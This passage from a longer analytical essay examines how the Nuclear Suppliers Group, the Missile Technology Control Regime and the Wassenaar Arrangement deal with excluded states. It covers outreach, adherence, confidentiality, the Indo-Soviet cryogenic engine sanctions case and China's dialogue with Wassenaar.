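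The third seminar was much smaller and took place over lunch on 15 October 2009 at Hungary's mission to the United Nations. The record published by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2009) consists of three presentations, all by officials of member governments, and includes no questions from the audience.

One of the three, the American official Richard Goorevich, was more candid than the group usually is in its public papers. He explained that the original guidelines gave parties to the NPT "a well-meaning benefit of signature", meaning that a supplier mostly checked that the buyer's paperwork was in order. The non-proliferation principle made a sale also depend on the supplier's trust in the buyer, and Goorevich called it the only subjective element in the guidelines. His account supports the importing states' complaint about refusals that go beyond the treaty.

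The German speaker, Florian Laudi, showed how his country's export office trained officials abroad in licensing, customs work and drafting laws. The European programmes he described had reached countries including China, Ukraine, Malaysia and Morocco. Such training helps governments that want to control their exports, but it teaches officials to apply the rules and gives them little chance to dispute them.

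### Side events at NPT review conferences

Since then the group has mostly briefed outsiders at the NPT's review conferences, where diplomats from nearly all parties are already present. It held side events at the 2015 and 2022 conferences, and a joint one with the Zangger Committee in New York on 15 May 2026.

In slides it presented in 2026, the Nuclear Suppliers Group explained how it publishes changes to its control lists. After each plenary, it posts the agreed changes on its website. Every three years, it sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA, which reissues its circular INFCIRC/254. Each member chooses whether to apply a change after the website posting or after the circular is reissued, so two members may use different versions of the same entry for a couple of years. An importer that reads only the circulars may miss a change that some suppliers already apply.

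One slide describes a 2025 amendment to the entry on turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. The members lowered the range of outlet temperatures that the entry covers to match the machines' actual operating temperatures, and added helium to the gases. A manufacturer outside the group can learn from the slide what changed and roughly why, but not who proposed the change or whether anyone opposed it. The IAEA published the full set of amendments from 2023 to 2025 on 21 April 2026, shortly before the conference.

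### How a state becomes an adherent

At all these events the members have encouraged other states to adhere to the guidelines. To do so, a government writes to the IAEA's Director General, declaring that it will follow the guidelines, and asks the Agency to publish the letter as an information circular. The group neither approves the declaration nor checks whether the government keeps to it. Governments with questions can reach the group's chair through Japan's mission in Vienna.

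Adherence gives a state no rights, but it has some benefits. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to control exports that could help others build weapons of mass destruction. A small administration can meet much of this duty by copying lists that specialists keep up to date, and the members offer advice on how to do this. They also take adherence into account if the state later applies for membership.

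Adopting the guidelines may also benefit a government commercially. In 2005 the members agreed to make effective export controls in the buyer's country a criterion for supplying nuclear material and equipment, and a factor to consider when selling dual-use items. A government that adopts and enforces the guidelines should therefore look like a safer customer, though the members do not promise this. A letter adopting the guidelines would do little for a buyer that did not enforce them.

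An adherent has no seat or vote. It also cannot see other countries' refusal notices, which is a problem for members too. If an adherent's firm receives an order for vacuum pumps that a member refused the month before, the adherent's licensing officers cannot look up the refusal and may approve the sale in good faith.

Reitmann nevertheless thinks the group should spread its rules through adherence by outside states rather than by adding members. Each new member makes consensus harder to reach, and most states outside the group are small countries that export no nuclear goods and have little interest in joining. Their ports still matter, because the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which supplied Libya and North Korea, reportedly used more than thirty shipping points.

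Member governments have sought wider approval for this approach. In *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024), the Vienna Group of Ten proposed that the next NPT review conference welcome states' increasing adherence to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Despite the Vienna Group's name, eleven governments signed the paper, all members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, according to IPS's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (2026). The parties therefore endorsed neither this proposal nor any new request for transparency.

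### Plenary results and closed papers

The group has disclosed less about its plenaries in recent years. From 1992 it issued a public statement after each one, and in the 2019 edition of INFCIRC/539 the members described this as their regular practice. The 2026 edition omits that description. A version of the group's *Documents* page from between the 2022 and 2026 editions lists no plenary statement after Brussels in 2021. Reitmann attributes the lack of a statement in 2022 to poor relations between Russia and the West. The consensus rule gives every member a veto over what the group tells outsiders, much as it did in 1977.

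Outsiders can still learn the main results from the chair. Tropepi reported them to the review conference on behalf of the Argentine chair (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026), and the members added some details in the 2026 edition of INFCIRC/539. In Buenos Aires in 2023, the members approved an updated paper on raising awareness of export controls. In Rio de Janeiro in 2024, they completed a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practices and decided to leave the relevant paragraph of the guidelines unchanged. That decision matters to countries that hope to import enrichment technology, but Tropepi did not give the reasons for it.

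The most recent plenary in these accounts took place in Cape Town in 2025, the group's fiftieth year. The members finished revising their advice on controlling technology that leaves a country as knowledge or data, and on helping companies comply with export rules. That week they also held a seminar with African governments that were applying the guidelines or considering doing so.

The group's members do not share refusal notices, the plenary's agenda or the national statements made there with outsiders. When Reitmann wrote in 2023, the group also did not announce when its plenary and working bodies would meet.

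Members usually defend confidentiality by saying it allows frank discussion, an argument that fits some of this material better than the rest. Refusal notices are also sensitive because publishing one could show a smuggler which of its front companies officials had identified. A published agenda might warn a country that its purchases were under discussion. The case for publishing national statements is less clear, because delegates who expect the public to read their words may save important points for private conversations. Announcing the date of a technical meeting seems unlikely to make anyone less frank.

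### Reitmann's six proposals

In July 2023, a week before the Buenos Aires plenary, Reitmann proposed six changes. He expected resistance, particularly from China and Russia, but thought groups of willing members could carry out several of them without waiting for consensus.

He asked the group to publish a complete list of adherents on its website. The adherents' letters were scattered through the IAEA's circulars, and searches of the online archive gave incomplete results. A government considering adherence could use a list to find others that had already adhered and ask them about it. According to the 2026 edition of INFCIRC/539, the website now includes such a list.

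Reitmann also wanted better publicity. He found INFCIRC/539 long and clumsily written, with the replies to common criticisms buried inside it, and recommended separate material for governments, industry and civil society. The group has made some progress, including the awareness paper of 2023 and the slides of 2026. But INFCIRC/539 is still about a dozen pages of numbered paragraphs, including the awkward phrase "the review of the review" of a document. The *Chair's Corner* for 2026 on the group's website contained a welcome and a note that more information would follow soon.

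His third proposal was for the chair to do more outreach, especially events where adherents could describe their experience. The Cape Town seminar with African governments came close, since its purpose was to share experience of applying the guidelines. The industry workshop of April 2024 did not, because only members and the company representatives they nominated took part.

Reitmann suggested giving governments that are thinking of adhering a template for the letter to the IAEA, a detailed account of the legal and administrative changes involved, and information about training. The members had already explained the link with Resolution 1540 in 2019. The group has largely not acted on Reitmann's proposal. The 2026 edition describes what the letter should contain but provides no template, and the good-practice papers listed in that year's slides do not include a guide to adherence.

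He also urged the members to publish plenary agendas and national statements. He argued that the statements would show outsiders the range of opinion within the group, and that developing countries such as Brazil, Argentina and South Africa support peaceful nuclear trade from inside it. Publishing prepared statements would leave the discussion confidential. The members have given no sign of accepting his proposal. In the 2026 edition they describe only what a typical agenda contains and repeat their defence of closed meetings.

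The last proposal was to announce when the plenary and the working bodies meet, so that adherents, other governments and independent experts could send comments while members were still preparing their positions. In 2026 the members invited technical questions and described which body considers changes to the lists, but they offered no calendar and no procedure for outside comments. An excluded state that wants to influence a list entry must therefore guess when to write. It can more easily ask a friendly member to raise the matter. Any member could also help by publishing its own plenary statement, which does not appear to need the others' consent.

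## The Missile Technology Control Regime and the open code that followed it

The nuclear suppliers had taken more than two years to publish their guidelines. The founders of the MTCR also negotiated in secret, for about four years, but they announced the group and published its rules on the same day, 16 April 1987. Excluded states could read the rules from the start, so later disputes were about the rules' content rather than their secrecy.

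### Four years of talks among seven governments

In November 1982 President Reagan directed American officials to restrain the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, traces the directive to worries about programmes in Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India. These programmes relied on parts and know-how from a few industrial countries. The United States raised the problem with the other members of the G7: Canada, France, Italy, Japan, Britain and West Germany.

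Space rockets were the contentious issue. A rocket that launches satellites uses nearly the same technology as one that carries a warhead, so the Americans wanted to control both. They took about 18 months to persuade all the others. Controls on space technology would cover dual-use goods as well as munitions, and could harm joint space projects and relations with developing countries.

The seven founders left out China and the Soviet Union, then the main seller of complete missiles. American officials said they wanted to settle terms with close allies first and invite others later, much as Iklé and Lord had suggested for the nuclear group in 1974. Bowen thinks it more likely that Washington expected Moscow to be uninterested or hostile because the Soviet Union profited from missile exports. He adds that the founders meant the regime to discriminate, since a state had to earn membership through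 good behaviour. Moscow and Beijing concluded that the regime was directed against them.

The founders published the rules but little else, so outsiders lacked the record of what the drafters meant by them. France, Italy and West Germany did not publicly announce that they had joined, according to Ozga's *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (1994). Members keep the records of their meetings confidential because they exchange intelligence there. Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), a first-hand account of the negotiations by a former Pentagon official, had only a limited printing. Vann Van Diepen, who led American work on the regime for many years, writes in a later foreword that people still routinely misunderstand parts of the text.

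### The thresholds and the clause on space programmes

The founders set the payload threshold for Category I at 500 kg because they took this to be the minimum weight of a crude nuclear warhead. They set the range threshold at 300 km because they saw this as the distance that mattered in the most compact regions where someone might fire such a missile, chiefly the Middle East. Category I of the control list, called the annex, includes subsystems such as engines and guidance sets. Category II covers less sensitive items, including propellants, structural materials and flight instruments.

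The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* allow a member to override the presumption against a Category I export only on rare occasions, when the buyer's government gives binding assurances and the seller's government takes responsibility for keeping the item to its stated use. Members decide Category II exports case by case, taking into account factors that include the buyer's missile and space programmes. In January 1993 the members extended the presumption of refusal to missiles of any size that they judge a buyer intends to use to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

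The guidelines also state that they are "not designed to impede national space programs", as long as such programmes "could not contribute" to delivering weapons of mass destruction. The test therefore depends on what a programme could do rather than what its government intends. The regime's own summary, *Missile Technology Control Regime*, describes launcher technology as virtually identical to ballistic missile technology, so it's hard to see how any country's launcher programme could pass.

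### The cryogenic engine dispute

India's space agency, ISRO, was planning a rocket to put communications satellites into a high orbit. For the upper stage it wanted a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and gets more energy from its propellants than other types. The Hindu reports that the United States, Japan and France either refused to provide the technology or asked an exorbitant price. In January 1991 ISRO signed a 2.35 billion rupee contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet space trading agency, for two finished stages and the technology to make more in India. *Cryogenic Rocket Engines from Russia* (1993), a minister's answer in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, explains that ISRO had tested a small cryogenic engine of its own in 1989 and bought the Soviet design to save time.

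Anyone with the annex could see that the engine was in Category I. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) gives the limit as a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1.1 million newton-seconds. The Soviet engine produced 7.5 tonnes of thrust, about 74,000 newtons, and the Indian engine later modelled on it burns for about twelve minutes. Together these figures give roughly 53 million newton-seconds, nearly fifty times the limit. S. Chandrashekhar, an official at ISRO's headquarters, warned that the deal would bring American sanctions and that the weakened Soviet Union would give way. He later said nobody at ISRO would listen.

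The United States imposed the sanctions under a 1990 law. As Ozga describes it, the law applied when a seller outside the regime transferred controlled items to a buyer outside it, so sanctions depended on the seller's non-membership as well as on what it sold. On 11 May 1992 the State Department barred Glavkosmos and ISRO for two years from receiving licensed American exports, selling to the United States and winning US government contracts. The department's *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) said that all the regime's members had found the sale inconsistent with the guidelines.

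An Indian official had said that the engines would launch communications satellites. Richard Boucher, a State Department spokesman, replied that the technology was "virtually identical, no matter what the purpose of it is". He argued that governments therefore had to base their limits on the technology (Scherr, 1992, *Missile Technology Sale Draws U.S. Sanctions*).

Days earlier, Russia's first deputy prime minister, Gennadi Burbulis, had proposed that neutral international experts clear the sale. The spokesman for the American embassy in New Delhi took "neutral" to mean the regime's 18 members, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* (1992). On that reading, the states that wrote the rule would also judge whether Russia had broken it.

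#### India's case and the American reply

Indian MPs debated the sanctions the day after Washington imposed them. In the official record, Lok Sabha's *Re. U.S. Sanctions Against ISRO and Glavkosmos* (1992), Jaswant Singh of the opposition argued that the United States could not impose the regime's rules on a country that had never accepted them. He suspected Washington of protecting its own companies, and asked whether it had earlier offered India the same kind of engine at an excessive price and then objected to a French offer. He also pointed out that it had sold Harpoon missiles to Pakistan.

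Another MP, Saifuddin Choudhury, said the regime's members wanted to keep Third World countries from using space for farming, weather forecasting and remote sensing. The minister, Margaret Alva, said in reply to the debate that India's space programme was purely peaceful and that the contract did not violate the regime's provisions.

Judging by the published text, Alva was wrong about the provisions. Singh's comparison with Harpoon is also weak, because Harpoon is a short-range anti-ship missile, well below the Category I thresholds. The commercial complaint is more serious. Choudhury said that an American company, General Dynamics, had bid for the project in 1989, after the regime began. If so, Washington did not object to every sale of such engines to India. But he did not say whether the company had also offered the know-how.

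India also had a good technical argument. Hydrogen stays liquid only below minus 253 degrees Celsius, so a crew could not easily keep a hydrogen-fuelled missile ready to fire. According to The Space Review, an online magazine, experts consider cryogenic engines unusable for long-range missiles. At least for the finished engine, this weakens Boucher's claim that the technology was the same whatever its purpose.

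The know-how was a better reason for concern. To build the engine, Indian companies had to master vacuum brazing, a way of joining metal parts, and make turbopumps that spin at very high speed. These skills could plausibly help a missile programme. Lynn Davis, who led the American negotiators, similarly distinguished between selling engines and teaching India to make them.

Washington had other reasons to distrust civilian labels on rockets. Argentina had described its Condor II rocket as a satellite launcher, but in July 1988 American intelligence revealed that the project's goal was to provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each. Bowen adds that West European companies had supplied the project, although several of their governments belonged to the regime. The case supports both the American fear about space rockets and the complaint that members enforced their rules unevenly.

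#### The changed contract

In June 1993 the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions over the same sale and waived them while it negotiated with Moscow. *Rocket Engine Sale Stalls Russian Premier's Visit* (Dybvik, 1993) reported that American officials also refused to discuss space cooperation until the Russians settled the matter. Russia stood to gain access to the commercial launch market and a part in the American space station.

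The two governments agreed on 15 July that Russia would freeze the sale, renegotiate it without the technology, and seek membership of the regime. In return, the United States would open talks on commercial cooperation in space, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993). The next day a Russian official handed India's ambassador a paper invoking *force majeure*, the clause that excuses a party when events prevent it from fulfilling a contract. Under the revised contract India received seven finished stages instead of two, but no technology or training.

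Glavkosmos claimed that it had already transferred about 80 per cent of the technology to India, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*. An American diplomatic source replied that India could not complete the engines without the rest.

In 1995 the MP D. Venkateswara Rao asked why Russia's entry into the regime should change a 1991 contract it had inherited. The minister, Bhuvnesh Chaturvedi, cited "geo-political reasons" and said the two sides had agreed on the change, according to the Lok Sabha's *Space Technology* (1995). The nuclear suppliers had exempted existing contracts in 1975, but the sellers in those cases belonged to the group. India was only a buyer, and Washington acted against India's supplier under American law.

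Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, told a parliamentary hearing that cancelling would remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States in satellite launching. He also valued American goodwill at about $600 million, against $350 million from India, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). His remark about competition comes closer than any other evidence in the case to supporting the cartel charge, because an official of a supplier state described keeping out a newcomer as a benefit. But Koptev was defending an unpopular decision before critics who accused the government of selling out Russia's interests, and his remark is poor evidence of Washington's motive. When Subramanian later asked Alexander Dunayev, the chairman of Glavkosmos, why Russia had yielded, Dunayev blamed the regime's rules (*Interview with Alexander I. Dunayev*).

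Chaturvedi expected "a little delay". ISRO started its own engine project in 1994, after its chairman had predicted that an Indian engine would be ready in about four years. The rocket first flew in 2001 with a Russian engine that was heavier and less efficient than promised, and the rocket lifted 1.5 tonnes instead of the planned 2.5. An Indian cryogenic engine first succeeded in flight in January 2014, according to The Space Review. The refusal doesn't explain the whole delay, because an ISRO study team had recommended in 1983 that India build the engine itself, and the agency then spent years deciding whether to buy or build.

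### Visits, briefings and adherence

Russia told the United States in 1992 that it already followed the guidelines, but the United States sanctioned Glavkosmos anyway. The guidelines welcome adherence by all states but do not define it. A government can copy the rules into its law and declare itself an adherent, as South Africa did, and each member then decides whether to recognise the claim. Ozga found that the United States had recognised such claims only after signing a bilateral agreement. American recognition mattered because the sanctions law applied to states outside the regime. In the nuclear group, by contrast, a letter to the IAEA is enough and no member has to approve it.

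NTI lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents that the members recognise, and Israel, North Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia as less formal ones. For some states, including Sweden, Argentina and Hungary, adherence was a step towards the membership they later gained. For others it was a response to pressure. China, Israel and South Africa expressed interest in the regime only after members had begun to scrutinise their exports or had sanctioned them.

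The regime's outreach began largely as recruitment. Members held a meeting for West European non-members in about 1988 and another in Warsaw in March 1992 for the new governments of Eastern Europe. They also sent fact-finding missions to possible members, and Japan urged China, North Korea, Argentina and Brazil to adopt the guidelines. A meeting in Vienna in June 1993 covered how governments license and police missile exports.

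The chair, which rotates among host governments, now visits non-member capitals on the members' behalf, and technical experts brief outsiders on the annex. The chair can take a government's objection back to the members but cannot promise a change. The experts can explain to a licensing officer or manufacturer what an entry covers, but usually after the members have agreed on it. Neither would have helped ISRO much, because it could already read the entry for its engine and needed someone to decide whether a civil buyer should have an exception.

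In 1994 Ozga proposed something similar, a binding agreement with a way to settle disputes over the guidelines and guaranteed access to dual-use technology for states that would use it peacefully. The members have kept a voluntary arrangement in which each applies the rules at its own national discretion (MTCR, 2017).

### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, launched in November 2002, is open to any state. Subscribers promise to show restraint in developing and spreading ballistic missiles, to report each year on their missile and space-launch programmes, and to give notice before launches. The code has no control list and does not commit any state to refuse an export.

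The regime's members wrote the first draft and then negotiated over it with other governments at meetings in Paris and Madrid in 2002. Outsiders could therefore argue about the rules before anyone adopted them, which the nuclear and missile groups had never let them do with their guidelines. But they were amending the suppliers' draft, and those who wanted technology in return for restraint did not get it.

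The code now has 145 subscribers, about four times the regime's membership. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *HCoC Newsletter 7* (2026), 74 delegations had registered for the code's annual meeting in Vienna on 28 and 29 May 2026, where Jordan took the chair. For the first time, the chair works in a troika, with its predecessor, Uruguay, and with Ghana. None of the three belongs to the MTCR, so states excluded from the regime run a body that deals with missiles, although that body does not decide who may buy them.

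Critics of the code complain mainly that it asks for little. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) explains that the code sets no deadline for launch notices and does not firmly define which missiles and space launchers they should cover. It also does not bind states that stay out. In July 2026 China, which has not subscribed, tested an intercontinental missile without alerting others, according to American officials. On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments called at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva for one day's notice of such launches, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies demand 24-hour notice for ballistic missile launches*. Russia is a subscriber, and at the May meeting the European Union condemned its missile strikes on Ukraine.

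A government that joins the code agrees to share some information about its own rockets, and can then question other subscribers about theirs. If the code had existed in 1992, India could have used it to explain its space programme every year, but India would still have needed a Russian licence for the engine technology.

### Montreux and the American rule on drones

In 2022 the MTCR's members met in Montreux, Switzerland, and adopted a message for the regime's 35th anniversary. In it they listed the subjects they discuss, including procurement trends, unlisted goods and technology that leaves a country as knowledge. They also called their guidelines and annex an international benchmark for best practice. The list is useful to outsiders mostly as a sign of where new controls may come. By 2022 India had been a member for six years, but China had still not joined.

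In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat some large Category I drones as Category II if they flew slower than 800 km per hour, partly to increase sales, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), by the State Department official Christopher Ford, describes the change as a new national approach that followed an American effort to reform the regime's own controls. In January 2025 President Biden also told agencies to be more flexible about exporting some Category I missiles and space launchers to partners with strong export controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* reports.

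A speed limit can be defended on security grounds. When the founders announced the regime, an American official defended excluding crewed aircraft partly because missiles offered greater speed and surprise, and a slow drone also offers less of both than a missile. He also said that comparable controls on an aircraft market worth tens of billions of dollars a year were not feasible, so trade influenced what the regime covered from the beginning.

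An excluded state could fairly object to who may redraw the technological line. In 1992 the United States told India that the technology alone decided the matter and that a peaceful purpose made no difference. In 2020 it moved the line for its own exports without the other members' agreement, which it could do because each member judges its own sales. The annex changes only by consensus, and it still puts a slow drone in Category I if the drone meets the range and payload thresholds.

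## The Wassenaar Arrangement's public lists and private exchanges

The founders of the MTCR left the Soviet Union out in 1987. In 1995, the governments setting up the Wassenaar Arrangement, a new group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, brought Russia in before they had finished writing the rules. Most of these governments had belonged to CoCom, the Western committee on strategic exports, or cooperated with it. CoCom dated from 1949, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026).

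### From CoCom to Wassenaar

With the Cold War over, CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it and create a broader group. CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, but its former members kept using its control lists at home until they agreed on new ones in July 1996. The history in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) records that governments suspended the first plenary in April 1996 for lack of consensus. When it resumed in July, 33 governments adopted the founding document, called the Initial Elements. The group is named after the suburb of The Hague where governments had agreed to create it.

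Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia now had the same vote on the control lists as the states that had once used such lists against them. The new group also publishes its lists in full, whereas CoCom had worked largely out of public view.

The founders also dropped CoCom's practice of jointly vetting sales, which had prompted Giscard's complaint about the Polish electronics order. Under the Initial Elements, the decision to sell or refuse is "the sole responsibility" of each member. A government that objects to another member's sale can only try to persuade that member to refuse the licence. In 2018 the Dutch company ASML received a Chinese order for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which is used to make the most advanced chips and is on the Wassenaar list. The United States reportedly campaigned to stop the Dutch government from granting a licence, but it could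 not veto one.

CoCom had a known adversary, whereas the Wassenaar members declare that they target no state and aim only to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms. But in the paragraph of the Initial Elements just before that declaration, they undertake to cooperate in keeping arms and sensitive dual-use items from the military of any state whose behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern" to them. The members name no such state in advance, and they alone decide which states qualify.

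Wassenaar members have not always agreed on how to treat particular countries. At a US Senate hearing in April 2000, Senator Fred Thompson said that Washington and its allies agreed that some countries were of concern but disagreed about what to do about them, and about China. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said that the group's most advanced industrial economies saw China as "an important market, not a threat". Given that disagreement, the group could hardly have acted as a bloc against China at that time.

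### What members tell one another about outsiders

The Wassenaar Arrangement describes its purpose as promoting transparency, but most of this transparency is among members, who report to one another on their trade with non-members under the Initial Elements.

| Items | What members report | When | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight categories of arms, from tanks to small arms | Deliveries | Every six months | Recipient state, quantity and, except for missiles, model |
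| Dual-use list | Refused licences | Twice a year, in aggregate | Destination, item, quantity, reason |
| Sensitive and very sensitive dual-use items | Refused licences | One by one, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 | Names and addresses of the buyer and any agents, stated use, reason |
| Sensitive and very sensitive dual-use items | Licences granted or goods transferred | Twice a year, in aggregate | Destination, item, quantity |

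Suppose a marine research institute in an excluded state orders a sonar from the sensitive list, and the supplier's government refuses the licence because it suspects that the navy wants the equipment. Within 60 days, the other 41 members should receive the institute's name and address, its stated use for the sonar and the reason for the refusal. The institute's own government receives no copy, so if the suspicion is wrong, nobody who could correct it has seen it. For items on the two sensitive lists, a member that approves a sale another member refused in the previous three years has a duty to report the approval to the other members, which have already been told of the suspicion.

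Members also exchange more general information about non-members. An appendix to the Initial Elements suggests including a country's procurement networks and the routes they use, its sensitive end-users, and its "projects of concern", along with the technology each project still lacks. In 1998 the plenary approved a set of questions, since revised twice, to help members judge whether a country is buying too many weapons. They cover, for example, whether the state wants prestige or a tactical advantage, whether it intends to copy what it buys, and whether it might use the weapons to violate human rights. The questions are public, so an excluded state can work out how members will assess it, but it cannot read their assessment.

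Members treat all the information they exchange as "privileged diplomatic communications", and the confidentiality extends to their discussions and use of it. Their reason for keeping refusal notices and smuggling intelligence secret is much the same as the nuclear suppliers', but it is weaker for totals. The members published one total in their 1997 public statement, which reported that non-members had imported about 15 billion dollars' worth of military equipment a year in 1995 and 1996. The chair's statements for 2023, 2024 and 2025 contain no figures for sales or refusals, so outsiders cannot use them to check the group's promise not to impede genuine civilian trade. These statements give outsiders even less evidence than the nuclear group's 1997 refusal rate did.

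Some of the arms data is available elsewhere. The members took their first seven categories from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a public record to which governments report voluntarily. No comparable register covers refused dual-use licences.

### Lists as a public good

Anyone can read the control lists on the group's website. The munitions list has 22 main entries, and the dual-use list has nine categories, from special materials to aerospace. The members revise both lists every year. They have also published 25 guidance papers for governments, on subjects including arms brokers, re-exports and the transfer of technology by email or word of mouth.

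The published texts show a few signs of disagreement. A footnote to the Initial Elements records that Russia and Ukraine treat the dual-use list as a "reference list" to help select goods that matter for making weapons. France shared this reservation until 2009, when it asked the others to remove its name. A buyer can infer that member governments did not all regard listed items in the same way, but not how any of them would decide a particular licence.

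In August 2026 Molnár, the head of the group's secretariat, spoke at the conference of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales and has many parties outside the group. He called the lists "not only a global standard but a public good" and suggested that treaty parties could use the munitions list as a template for their own laws (Molnár 2026, *General Debate Statement*). Many non-members already follow the supplier groups' lists and practices voluntarily (SIPRI, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*). China's justice ministry, for example, stated in 2024 that some of the items China controls, including drones, come from the Wassenaar list.

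The lists are a public good in the sense that one government can use them without taking anything away from the others. A government can also see from them which goods its companies may have trouble buying. Members gain too when others copy the lists. A diplomatic source in Vienna told The Star that the group wants non-members, including China, to apply strong controls to create a "level playing field". If an outsider sells freely what members refuse to sell, members' companies lose orders and the controls achieve less. Members therefore have both commercial and security reasons to offer the lists to others, and it is hard to tell from the offer which matters more.

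The Wassenaar Arrangement's annual statement has become less informative. In December 1996 the members announced that none of them supplied arms to the parties to the war in Afghanistan, and in 2000 and 2001 they named the UNITA rebels in Angola. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2016 Outcomes* (2016) refers only to "specific geographic regions of concern", and recent chairs have used nearly the same words. This vagueness predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but both countries are members, which makes a franker text even less likely.

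### Briefings for 45 partner countries

The group has no observer status, so non-members cannot attend its meetings. At first the members offered few alternatives. They agreed in 1997 to seek dialogue with non-members, and the chair began visiting some of them in 2003. The first outreach seminar, held in Vienna in October 2004, drew representatives of more than 50 organisations, including non-member governments, research institutes, companies and the media. The members concluded that they needed to engage more with industry, and they followed up the next year by meeting companies in their own countries.

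A non-member that wants regular contact now registers its interest with the chair or the secretariat. Forty-five countries have done so, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Outreach* page, which doesn't name them. The members hold two regular events for these partners in Vienna, a briefing on the results of each plenary and the Enhanced Technical Briefing on list changes, licensing and enforcement. The members may also visit a country that invites them, if the plenary agrees. In 2016 they adopted what they described as internal guidelines for this outreach.

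The technical briefings have been less regular than the description implies. The one in 2023 was the first since 2018, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023). The group had planned one for June 2020, but the pandemic kept even the members from holding a plenary until late 2022. The chair's statement for 2024 does not mention a technical briefing.

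On 16 June 2025, 31 partner countries and members sent representatives to the next event. The audience included both importers and producers of arms and dual-use goods. Ambassador Kaifu Atsushi of Japan, who chaired the plenary that year, encouraged governments to keep their own lists up to date. The chair of the Experts Group, which prepares changes to the lists, explained the main amendments of the previous two years with specialists from France, Japan, Britain and the United States. Other speakers covered how to apply the controls, and several partners described their own systems.

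This is useful to a licensing officer who has copied the lists, because an entry can depend on a technical definition that only a specialist can explain. It is less useful to a government that thinks an entry is unfair, because the plenary has already adopted an amendment by the time that government hears about it. The group describes no procedure for submitting an objection and no duty to answer one. A partner could informally persuade a member's expert to raise the point in the next review, but the other 41 members would all have to accept the change.

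#### How outsiders can change a list

Excluded states influence the control lists more by making the goods themselves than by criticizing the group. The members' published criteria for listing a dual-use item include its availability outside the group and whether they can control it effectively. In 2002 they eased the limits on digital computers and freed general-purpose microprocessors from control, taking into account wide availability and the diversity of suppliers. In 2016 they relaxed controls on some industrial lasers because civilian products had improved quickly.

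Once companies outside the group sell a comparable product, refusing an export mostly sends the order to them. This gives members a reason to drop the product from the list, with or without outreach. China now produces many of the listed goods, so it can put this kind of pressure on members. A country that only imports such goods has to wait for others to apply that pressure.

### Five rounds of talks with China

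China has had closer talks with the group than most other non-members have. *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2010), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists five rounds of dialogue, in April 2004, May 2005, June 2006, December 2007 and November 2008. The first two took place in Vienna and dealt with the principles of export control, according to a government white paper published by China Daily (2005). The ministry wrote that the two sides had learned from each other's experience.

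It did not explain why there was no sixth round. The most likely explanation is that the talks were not going to lead to Chinese membership. China had applied unsuccessfully to the missile group, the MTCR, in 2004, and the non-governmental organisation Saferworld reported in 2015 that Chinese policy elites thought an application to Wassenaar unlikely until the MTCR admitted China. But the talks continued for four years after the 2004 application, so its failure cannot be the whole explanation.

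China's own controls may also have been an obstacle. In May 2010 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2010) said the country's nuclear, biological, chemical and missile controls were basically in line with those of the supplier groups. It did not say the same of its controls on conventional arms and related dual-use goods, which Wassenaar covers. If that gap remained after five rounds, members may have seen little point in a sixth, though neither side has said so.

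China and the Arrangement's members stayed in contact after 2008. The Star's diplomatic source said that China attends the regular briefings and has never applied to join. It is one of dozens of listeners at these briefings, whereas it met the members alone in the earlier talks.

In 2022 China's foreign ministry complained that Wassenaar and the other groups had not fully resolved their "inadequacy in inclusiveness and transparency", and accused certain countries of trying to turn them into "a new COCOM". China's complaint about exclusion is weaker because it has not applied to join, although it could reasonably expect some member to block its application. The comparison with CoCom does not fit Wassenaar's rules, since Russia has a vote and no member can veto another's sale. It better describes what the United States was asking of the Dutch government over ASML's machine, outside those rules.

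### The plenary of December 2025

The members held their most recent reported plenary in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, chaired by Kaifu. According to his statement for the Wassenaar Arrangement, they updated or clarified the entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They removed certain temperature sensors, along with underwater vision and light systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. They also revised their guidance on how companies should organise compliance with export rules, and reviewed pending membership applications without naming the applicants.

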